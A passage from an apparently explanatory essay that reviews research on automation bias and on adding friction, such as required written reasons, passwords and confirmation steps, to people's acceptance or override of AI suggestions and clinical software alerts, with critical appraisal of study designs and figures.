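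Making people accountable had less effect on trained pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable did not perform significantly differently from the others. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also describes its results in terms of whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

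This comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised one, because a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check more without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers' instructions showed no effect, perhaps because airline pilots already feel so responsible that such instructions add little. The same could be true of doctors and judges, so a method that works on students may do less for them.

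### Extra work only for people who decline

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of requiring extra work for only one answer, although the work was supplying a number rather than a reason. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 is the reporting category for indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had to find and type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

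The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. They used the first three to test whether people would lose trust in an AI that began with three mistakes. Those mistakes made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven tables.

People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66%. In a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who had to supply the value still made fewer corrections. Beck and colleagues mention only the increase in accepted wrong figures in their abstract, so a reader could easily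 assume that the requirement made people less accurate.

This looks like a threshold effect. People became more willing to accept both correct and wrong figures, as the threshold model predicts when rejecting a figure takes more effort. They caught fewer of the wrong figures, when they should have caught more if the requirement had made them read the tables more carefully. Beck and colleagues expected this because survey researchers had already seen a similar effect, in which some respondents start saying "no" when a "yes" leads to a string of follow-up questions.

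A small part of the change may have come from real scrutiny. Someone who marked a figure as incorrect and then searched for the right value would sometimes find that the AI had been right, and could change their answer. That would reduce wrong rejections, and it might explain why raw accuracy rose slightly even though most of the scored figures were wrong. But only people about to reject a figure would find this out, so it can't explain why the others let more mistakes through.

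The requirement would have looked even better if nine out of ten figures had been right, because accuracy would have risen more at the same rates of each kind of error, as in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations.

Other results suggest why extra effort is a poor substitute for knowledge. Participants caught 82% of figures with a digit wrong and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. Catching the last kind required an understanding of the rules that many people lacked. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, money did make participants less likely to accept wrong answers, but they could always find the right answer with more work.

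Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. People who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. This doesn't show that sceptics make the best reviewers, because four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured people who doubted the AI. The sceptics' extra wrong rejections would have lowered their accuracy more if the AI had usually been right.

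Beck and colleagues call the effect of the requirement a weak tendency and note that it might grow as people tire in sessions longer than ten tables. They propose having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones marked wrong, so that nobody saves work by answering "correct".

In *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), adding a confirmation step to overrides had a much larger effect, raising acceptance of an AI's mental-health assessments by 22.9 percentage points. A program, not clinicians, generated the 480,000 decisions from recordings of 276 interviews. It chose at random whether to confirm the AI's assessment, move it up or down, or defer. When it chose an override whose probability was below the program's friction setting, it changed the override to a confirmation.

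More friction raises acceptance in this simulation because its designers programmed it to. Cenacchi and colleagues also conclude that the confirmation step barely slows decisions, since 95% of them took less than about 139 milliseconds, but a psychologist couldn't read the question in that time. The simulation may be useful for testing whether the buttons and logs work, but it is not evidence about how clinicians respond to friction.

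### Reasons for both answers

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested what happens when people must give a reason whether they accept or decline a suggestion. Students on a university data science course had up to 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a study using educational data. The AI model GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, and the students chose which ones it should carry out.

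The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the eight suggestions bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant source of data. A third misinterpreted what the study's results would mean, and the last recommended putting the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal. For each bad suggestion, there was a good one about the same aspect of the proposal. Tao checked 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that 147 were good or bad as intended.

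In the main comparison, 65 randomly chosen students accepted or rejected each suggestion without comment, while the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and about as many sound ones.

| | Decisions only | Decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
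| Sensitivity (d′), illustrative | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c), illustrative | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last two rows apply the signal-detection formulas to the averages that Tao and colleagues report. Without reasons, students declined 35% of flawed suggestions and 19% of sound ones, so d′ = Z(0.35) − Z(0.19) = −0.39 + 0.88, or about 0.5. With reasons, they declined 59% and 14%, so d′ = 0.23 + 1.08, or about 1.3. The calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the students as one person and all suggestions of the same quality as equally hard to judge.

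Judged by which suggestions the students accepted, asking for reasons had a scrutiny effect rather than merely making them suspicious. If their sensitivity had stayed at 0.5 and they had simply become readier to decline, until they declined 59% of the flawed suggestions, they would also have declined about 40% of the sound ones. Acceptance of sound suggestions would then have fallen from 81% to about 60%. Instead it rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

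In Tao and colleagues' study, 10 of the 64 students who wrote reasons accepted all eight suggestions (16%), compared with 20 of the 65 who didn't write reasons (31%), though this difference could still be due to chance. A third group of 62 students saw a screen more like a commercial writing assistant's, which first asked whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could select only one suggestion, so their individual choices can't be used. The group's answers to the first question are still valid, and 32% accepted everything.

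That figure is almost the same as the 31% among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. So adding clicks alone seems to have done little to stop people from accepting everything. Tao and colleagues go further and conclude that having to articulate a reason was what helped. Their experiment can't quite establish this, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, because writing a reason also takes time, which might have helped on its own. They suggest a test in which some students spend just as long writing something that doesn't involve evaluating the suggestion.

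Students took more than twice as long when they had to write reasons. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 37 seconds per suggestion compared with 15. Those who accepted every suggestion took 123 seconds with reasons and 53 without.

Three extra minutes per student prevented roughly one flawed suggestion from being accepted, since there were four flawed suggestions and acceptance of them fell by 24 points. Half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed, which Tao and colleagues say is well above the usual rate for current models. If only one in ten were flawed and students responded in the same way, preventing one from being accepted would take about 15 minutes. It could take longer, because people may look less carefully when mistakes are rare.

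### What the students wrote

The students' reasons were less encouraging than the acceptance rates. Tao read all 256 reasons that students gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. When students accepted one, the most common reason was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule without considering whether it applied, like the student who accepted an invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Students who accepted the unsuitable structure sometimes only repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow.

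Even students who correctly rejected a suggestion often missed what was wrong with it. The most common objection to the suggestion with the invented theory was that the theory contradicted the student's argument or was irrelevant to it. Twenty-four students gave this objection, 18 of them as their only one. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory or its references might be false. One of them had tried to verify the theory and thought that even the journal's name sounded made up.

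A student who rejects a fake theory because it disagrees with the proposal would presumably reject a real one for the same reason. Tao and colleagues point out that good academic writing deals with opposing evidence, so this habit could lead students to reject sound advice elsewhere. These rejections still count as correct in the sensitivity of 1.3, which depends only on what students accepted and rejected. Students did better with the false theory when asked for reasons, but for many the improvement didn't come from checking whether it was true.

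Students did better with the mistaken interpretation of results, where most of those who rejected the suggestion had spotted the faulty logic. They could find that mistake by thinking about the suggestion itself. Recognising an invented theory required knowledge of the field or a search outside the page, and having to write a reason doesn't provide either. Tao and colleagues worry that required reasons will therefore mostly help students who already know the subject. They couldn't test this because the students were anonymous and nobody had measured their prior knowledge.

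If people lack evidence, another approach is to make it easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and asked them whether to use each verdict or do more research. The documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen, and participants overwhelmingly named them as the most useful source of information. Participants opened the documents less often when the AI also explained its verdict in words. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much easy access improved decisions, but it suggests that people will check when checking takes little effort.

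### Why the two experiments came out differently

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work on one answer made people choose that answer less often. When Tao and colleagues required similar work for both answers, it helped people tell good suggestions from bad. The threshold model predicts the first result, and the second makes sense if writing a reason leads people to look at suggestions they would otherwise have accepted unread. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment knew, after the first suggestion at the latest, that either answer would need a reason, so they couldn't avoid writing one by accepting. Nobody had told them which answer to prefer, which is one of the conditions under which accountability encourages self-criticism.

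The two experiments differ too much to show that requiring work for both answers made the difference. One asked paid participants for a number when they checked someone else's tables, and the other asked students for a reason when they decided what would happen to their own writing. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people doing the same task to give reasons for declining, for accepting, for both or for neither, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Neither experiment did this, and neither tested working professionals. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave like their participants if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required additional documentation.

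The students' work was also anonymous and ungraded, so they had little to fear from giving a bad reason, although they discussed the AI's feedback in class afterwards. Tao and colleagues think that grading might have strengthened the effect by motivating students to write better reasons. It might also have encouraged them to write what they thought the teacher wanted to read. By contrast, doctors in a well-known trial of antibiotic prescribing wrote their reasons in patients' records under their own names, where others could read them.

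### Friction before the advice appears

Designers can also add friction earlier, before people see the machine's advice. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several of them in an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

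People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI only showed its suggestion and an explanation. But the designs that reduced wrong acceptances most got the worst ratings, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Friction may therefore give less help to the people who need it more, and Tao and colleagues have a similar worry about written reasons.

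Making people wait for a suggestion doesn't necessarily change the difference in effort between accepting and declining it. Someone who has waited 30 seconds can do either with equal ease. Asking people to answer first has a different effect, because they then have to give up their own answer to accept the machine's.

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) added friction only where people were likely to do well without help. They asked 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. A button let participants see which answer a language model would choose. In one group, participants who had beaten the model on a topic in a warm-up quiz had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. The screen with the second button asked whether they really wanted to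 see the prediction and showed the model's typical score beside their own.

People in this group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that friction can reduce over-reliance. The evidence is thin, because they recorded only final answers and don't know whether people who skipped the model's help would have benefited from it. Some participants had been looking at the model's answer out of curiosity or to double-check their own, and looking less often isn't obviously an improvement for them. With 100 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in accuracy.

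More surprisingly, people in the friction group also requested help less often in biology. Nobody had done well enough in the biology warm-up to trigger the second button, so requesting help was as easy for them as for everyone else. They also tended to rate the model lower and themselves higher. Collins and colleagues suspect that hearing about the model's poor scores in other subjects had made people doubt it in general.

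In the threshold model, the screen had changed both the effort of getting an answer and q, people's estimate of how likely the machine was to be wrong. An extra click affects only the cases where it appears, but a changed estimate can affect people's decisions in every other case. A hospital that adds a warning to its least reliable dosing recommendations therefore also needs to check whether doctors have started rejecting the reliable ones.

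## What happened when doctors had to justify going against advice?

The best-known test of required reasons in everyday medical work concerned antibiotics for coughs and colds. Viruses cause most of these infections, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of three ways to discourage this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Prescribing an antibiotic meant going against the software's advice.

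### The antibiotic trial

Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out the trial's design in advance. The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered a diagnosis, such as acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against one. It included a summary of the guideline. To go ahead, the clinician ticked a box and wrote a reason in their own words. The prompt included a warning that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would show that they had given no justification. Cancelling the order required no reason and left no such note.

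A clinician in a hurry could therefore leave the reason field empty and still prescribe with about two clicks. The remaining deterrent was that a colleague might open the record and find either a weak excuse or a note that no reason was given. In the threshold model, much of the cost gap g came from reputation, and the effort of typing was optional.

Another intervention, "suggested alternatives", showed clinicians a list of other treatments they could order and leaflets they could print for the patient. In the third, "peer comparison", clinicians received regular emails with their own rate of unnecessary prescribing and the subject line "You are a top performer" or "You are not a top performer". Neither intervention required clinicians to give a reason. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of the eight possible combinations, from no intervention to all three, for 18 months.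 All clinicians also received a short course on the guidelines.

| | Inappropriate prescribing at start | After 18 months | Estimated effect, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points, not significant |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify it, but also by 11 points in the control group, so about three-fifths of the fall would probably have happened without any prompt. The participants were volunteers who had taken a course on antibiotics, were paid, and knew researchers were studying their prescriptions. Prescribing was also declining over the longer term.

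*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* was a smaller randomised pilot of the same interventions. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the fall. A before-and-after comparison could therefore have misled a clinic that installed the justification prompt that year into crediting it with cutting inappropriate prescribing by four-fifths.

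The larger trial is good evidence that the prompt reduced prescribing, but not that writing a justification caused the reduction. The 2013 design lists several ways the prompt could work. The prompt shows clinicians what the guideline recommends, exposes their decision to colleagues, and lets them choose "no antibiotic" without doing anything further. Clinicians who received the prompt received all of these at once.

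Only the two interventions with a social element had significant effects, but the estimated effect of suggesting alternatives was almost as large as that of peer comparison. That estimate was less certain, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The results therefore don't establish that only social pressure works.

### When the prompts went away

The researchers followed the same practices for a year after the interventions ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports results from 7,489 visits. Among clinicians who had been writing justifications, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%. In the control group it continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%, and by the end the two groups did not differ significantly. Among clinicians who had received peer comparisons, it rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and remained significantly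 lower than in the control group.

If justifying prescriptions had taught clinicians to judge these infections better, we would expect more of the improvement to last. A simpler explanation for the relapse is that prescribing took less effort again, so some clinicians went back to it. But the prompt was also a reminder, and losing that reminder could also have caused the relapse. The researchers suggest that clinicians would quickly have noticed the missing prompts, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

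### The same device in the care of older people

In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024), Persell, Petito and colleagues used similar prompts against three habits that guidelines discourage clinicians from following when they treat older patients. The BEAGLE trial involved 371 clinicians at 60 practices in and around Chicago. Half of the practices received only a short course, and the other half also received the prompts for 18 months.

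One prompt appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or older with no history of the disease. Another appeared when a clinician ordered a urine test for a woman aged 65 or older without specific symptoms. Both described the possible harms and asked clinicians who still wanted the test to write a reason, which appeared in the patient's chart under the heading "Testing Justification". The third prompt warned against lowering blood sugar too aggressively in people aged 75 or older with diabetes, but didn't ask for a reason.

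Compared with the course alone, the prompts reduced PSA testing by 8.7 per 100 patients a year and urine testing by 5.5, but diabetes overtreatment by only 1.4. The PSA and urine prompts asked for reasons, and the diabetes prompt did not. The larger effects are what we would expect if asking for reasons mattered, but they could also be because leaving out a test is much easier than taking a patient off a drug that seems to be working. Nobody randomised which prompts asked for reasons, so the results can't separate these explanations.

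After adjustment, PSA testing fell by only 0.4 tests per 100 patients in the practices with prompts and rose by 8.2 in the others, so the prompts seem to have prevented an increase more than they reduced testing. Because of an error in the randomisation, the two groups also started far apart, averaging 30.9 tests per 100 patients in the practices with prompts and 18.7 in the others. Unusually high or low rates tend to move back towards the average, which may explain part of the difference in how testing changed.

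The urine result has a different weakness because it depends on how clinicians recorded symptoms. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, and recording such a symptom also stopped the prompt from appearing. A clinician could therefore improve the figures by testing fewer women or by entering "urinary frequency" before ordering the same test, which may make the record more useful but wouldn't prevent an unnecessary test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate overtesting from poor record-keeping.

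The antibiotic trial had a similar loophole, since both the prompt and the main outcome depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered. The researchers also planned to examine prescribing for other respiratory diagnoses, which would help reveal any relabelling.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the BEAGLE prompts stopped, PSA testing rose again among clinicians who had received them, and the small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared. Urine testing without a recorded reason stayed lower. Clinicians may have got used to testing less or to recording the symptom first. The researchers recommend leaving such prompts in place, or showing them less often so that clinicians don't tire of them.

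### Most alerts that ask for a reason do no better

These trials look encouraging, but hospitals had already been asking doctors for override reasons for years with little benefit. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles about medication alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. In the studies that checked patients' charts for such changes, prescribers accepted about 39% of pop-up alerts that interrupted them, compared with 62% of advice delivered in other ways. Requiring a reason was one of the most common variations on the pop-up, and it did not appear to raise acceptance. The only variation that did was dividing the work between professions, for example by sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor.

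This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide. Hussain and colleagues judged the effect of required reasons from a plot of acceptance rates, without a statistical test. They also compared different hospitals with different alerts. A hospital may start requiring reasons because its doctors ignore the alerts, so the requirement could look useless even if it had helped.

Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Some count only clicks in the alert window, while others also check whether the doctor later changed the prescription, for example by lowering the dose after dismissing the warning. Three of the studies used both methods. Their acceptance rates were 26%, 40% and 18% when they counted only clicks, and 41%, 66% and 47% when they included later changes. A hospital that counts only clicks could therefore record an override when the doctor had taken the advice.

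Still, the review suggests that requiring doctors to give a reason probably doesn't work everywhere hospitals try it. What could have made the antibiotic prompt different?

One possible explanation is visibility. Clinicians overriding a medication alert may only pick a reason from a list, and it may be stored where no colleague will look, while the antibiotic prompt put their own words in the patient's chart. The peer comparison emails support this explanation because they reduced prescribing through concern for reputation, without adding any work to the order. But none of these trials randomly assigned doctors to write either visible or hidden reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

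The antibiotic prompt also appeared rarely. In the follow-up year, the 248 clinicians saw about 30 patients each with the infections in question. If a clinician wanted to give antibiotics to a quarter of them, the prompt would have appeared seven or eight times that year, plus some more for sinusitis and sore throats. Many medication alerts appear far more often, so they are more likely to cause alert fatigue.

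### A telephone call and a password

The strictest alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan were both rare and hard to get past, so they help test the idea that rarity is what matters. They appeared when a doctor ordered two drugs that the manufacturers' package inserts say patients should not take together. To continue, the doctor had to get that day's password from a hospital pharmacist, enter it, and choose a reason from a set of buttons.

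*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of these alerts. The log contained 1,449, but many were repeats. Some doctors had pressed "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. Removing same-day repeats left 531 alerts, or about one for each of the hospital's 550 doctors. The researchers then merged repeat visits in which the same doctor ordered the same drugs for the same patient, which left 170. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 of these and went ahead in 111, or 65%.

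Roughly two times out of three, doctors obtained a password to prescribe a combination that the package insert warned against. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many more would have gone ahead if one click had been enough. Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that the password system is useful for safety, but their data can't establish that. The data show that doctors may override most alerts even when the alerts are rare and laborious to override.

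The reason seems to be that doctors thought some warnings applied to their patients and others didn't. They most often insisted on combining a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug for lowering blood fats. They overrode that alert 35 times and cancelled the order 8 times. When the alert was for an antidiarrhoeal drug with an iron supplement, they overrode it 7 times and cancelled the order 10 times. The telephone call and the password were the same in both cases, so the friction can't explain the difference.

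The doctors may have been right. The researchers found no harm from the interactions in the records of patients who received the drugs. But there were only 111 cases, and even if the records would have revealed every injury, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%.

Nasuhara and colleagues claim that the password made it impossible to override these alerts by accident, which seems right. A tired doctor might click "continue" without reading, but would notice something was wrong when they had to ring the pharmacy and type in a code. The system was much less successful at showing why doctors overrode the alerts. The buttons offered specific reasons, such as an emergency or a long interval between the two drugs, but doctors nearly always chose "others".

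In the arrangement that worked best in the review by Hussain and colleagues, pharmacists could discard irrelevant warnings before they reached the doctor. At Hokkaido, the software warned the doctor first, and the pharmacist held the password. Both arrangements take up a pharmacist's time, but only the first improves the warnings doctors see.

### Advice that fits the patient

The antibiotic prompt had an advantage over the Hokkaido alerts. Its designers switched it off for patients with other illnesses that might make the guideline inapplicable, so it was usually right when it appeared. Clinicians who wanted to override it would often have had no good reason to give.

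Gohil and colleagues (2024) ran two large trials, known as INSPIRE, in 59 American hospitals, one for pneumonia and the other for urinary tract infections. When a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a patient outside intensive care, the software estimated the chance that the infection was resistant to standard drugs. If that chance was below 10%, a prompt showed the estimate and recommended a standard antibiotic. The prompt was a soft stop, meaning doctors could still order the broader drug.

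Use of the broader drugs fell by about 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections, compared with hospitals that continued their usual efforts to improve prescribing. Patients did not stay longer in hospital or need intensive care noticeably sooner. The hospitals with prompts also gave doctors training and feedback, so the trials can't isolate the prompt's effect. The prompt also gave doctors a risk estimate they would have found hard to work out at the bedside. Doctors who change an order because they have learned that the risk is 4% have become more confident in the advice, and the number of clicks needed to refuse it may not matter to them.

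### When the stop is almost absolute

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested much stronger friction in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. One group of clinicians saw an alert that nearly blocked the second drug.

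The near-hard stops had the effect the researchers intended. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of them (111 of 194), compared with 14% of the alerts in the control group (20 of 148). None of the softer designs in this section produced such a large difference. But the trial ended early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had delays in getting treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

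The measure of success could count some of the harm as a benefit. If a patient needs both drugs and the doctor gives up on the order for half an hour, the doctor is logged as having heeded the warning. Only following the patient would reveal that the original order was right. Hussain and colleagues, who left hard stops out of their analysis, note that such blocks have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

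The alert prevented a dangerous combination dozens of times, with four delays in 194 alerts. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented and how ill the four patients became, and the share of reordered drugs doesn't measure either. Even with a good rule, a near-hard stop is risky because, as in the threshold model, enough friction deters doctors who are sure the rule is wrong for their patient. A better rule is wrong for fewer patients, but the override exists to protect those patients.

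### What doctors wrote

A written reason could at least help a hospital find those patients. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago entered during three pilot studies. The prompts concerned opioids, risky drug combinations in older people, and the tests that BEAGLE later targeted. As in the antibiotic trial, clinicians could leave the box empty, and the record would show that they had given no reason. They left it empty in about 36% of the cases where they could have given one.

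The reasons they did give averaged 29 characters, about the length of "acute pain, tried ibuprofen". Most fell into three groups. Some named a diagnosis or symptom, often in a single word such as "anxiety". Others gave context, for example that the patient had taken the drug for years, needed only a short course or had tried other treatments. The rest mentioned a conversation with the patient, in one case with just the word "discussed". Another common reason was that the benefits outweighed the risks, which could presumably be said of any prescription.

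Three physicians rated how appropriate each reason was and marked 65% as "uncertain". They saw only the text of the reasons, so they were judging the reasons as evidence, not the care. A doctor who typed "anxiety" may have thought hard about the patient for ten minutes, but a colleague reading the note can't tell, and the colleague's opinion is supposed to make the doctor careful. If one-word reasons cause no embarrassment, doctors will probably worry less about their reputations as they notice what others get away with.

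Some of the reasons were more useful for judging the software. The raters judged the reasons appropriate more often for tests than for opioids. In several of these cases, the patient had a symptom that justified the test, and the prompt appeared only because nobody had entered the symptom in the right field. *A Qualitative Description* recommends that hospitals read the reasons soon after installing a prompt so they can correct the rule. It also suggests that clinicians may learn to enter diagnoses in advance to avoid the prompt, which would make the rule look more accurate without changing any decisions.

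### Good rules and missing exceptions

The antibiotic trial shows fairly clearly that, when a rule is reliable, a visible request for reasons can reduce departures from the advice, at least while the request remains in place. But the trial counted every antibiotic prescribed for the listed diagnoses as a mistake, except when the patient had certain other conditions. It therefore measured how often clinicians rejected good advice but not how often they accepted bad advice, so its prescribing figures can't separate a scrutiny effect from a threshold effect.

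The difference matters for patients who need the antibiotic despite the diagnosis in their record, such as someone whose "bronchitis" is really pneumonia. Suppose that without the prompt, clinicians give antibiotics to 13% of patients who don't need them and 80% of those who do. With the prompt, they give them to only 6% of patients who don't need them, roughly the effect that Meeker and colleagues estimated. If clinicians distinguish the two kinds of patient as well as before and have only raised their threshold for prescribing, the share of patients who need antibiotics and get them falls to 66%, according to the signal-detection formulas. If they have looked more closely, it could still be 80% or higher. The figures for patients who need the drug are invented, because they can't be calculated from the trial's main outcome.

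With a good rule, even the worse possibility may be tolerable. If 1% of 10,000 patients are exceptions to the rule, the higher threshold prevents 693 unnecessary prescriptions and leaves 14 more people without an antibiotic they need, or about 50 prevented for each one missed. If 20% are exceptions, it prevents 560 and misses 280, or two for each. The prompt and the clinicians' behaviour are the same in both cases. Among patients who don't need an antibiotic, the share prescribed one falls from 13% to 6%.

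BEAGLE came closer to measuring the harm of following advice too readily, because it tracked patients' health as well as doctors' orders. Emergency care for urinary infections and high blood sugar did not increase. But among people with diabetes whose blood sugar had previously been kept very low, readings high enough to indicate poor control rose slightly, by about 0.5 per 100 patients. The extra cases came from advice that was sound for most older patients. Having to give a reason for declining it can't explain them, because the diabetes prompt was the only one in the trial that didn't ask for one.

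## Why are most medical alerts dismissed, and what do the logged reasons show?

In the trials of written justifications, going against the software's advice took more work than following it. With ordinary drug alerts it usually takes less, so the gap g is negative. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, and a warning appears that the two drugs interact. The doctor can override it by clicking a button or picking a reason from a menu. Following it means cancelling the order, choosing another antibiotic, checking that it suits the patient and entering a new order, which may set off another alert.

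### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that prescribers at ten American health organisations overrode 91% of the about 3.1 million interaction alerts they saw in 2016. Later figures from single hospitals are similar. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports an override rate of 88.2% at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, counting only alerts about very severe interactions.

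An override can be the right decision, so researchers have also asked clinicians to judge samples of overrides against patients' records. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019), from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a three-year study at one hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but the share varied greatly by alert type.

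| What the alert was about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient's allergy | 96.5% |
| Replacing a drug with one on the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| Two drugs that interact | 62% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

Doctors can have good reason to override duplicate alerts, which can appear when a patient simply needs two strengths of the same drug. Overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys are more worrying. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and that only 29.4% of the overrides in a sample were appropriate.

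These percentages depend on who is judging. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Judges within a study mostly agreed, but each study wrote its own criteria, so some of the variation may come from different standards. AHRQ PSNet also points out that the hospital in the three-year study used an older system that it had built itself, and results may differ on commercial systems.

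### Cheap clicks and irrelevant alerts

At an emergency department in Seoul, alerts appeared as text on the order screen, and doctors could ignore them without clicking anything. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked 382 of these alerts against the patients' records and found that only 28 were relevant to the patient. Doctors kept or re-entered their original order in 92.9% of cases, as we might expect when ignoring an alert takes no effort. They correctly ignored 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts. They followed 13 of the relevant ones and wrongly ignored the other 15.

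Most of these overrides were therefore correct, and making them harder would mainly have wasted the doctors' time. The 15 wrong overrides were still a serious failure, since doctors missed more than half of the alerts that mattered. Park and colleagues had picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher in the system as a whole.

The earlier model of checking shows how irrelevance and cheap dismissal work together. Let r be the share of alerts that are right, M the loss from overriding a correct one, s the cost of reading an alert properly, and h the extra work of following it. A doctor who overrides everything unread loses rM per alert on average. Reading is worthwhile only when

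r(M − h) > s

Suppose that M = 100, s = 5 and h = 40, and that 7% of alerts are right. Reading an alert then saves 0.07 × 60 = 4.2 on average, which is less than the effort of reading it (s = 5), so the doctor stops reading. If following the advice took no extra work, reading would save 7. If instead 40% of alerts were right and following them took as much work as before, reading would save 24. With these invented numbers, either change would make reading worthwhile, but making alerts more accurate helps far more.

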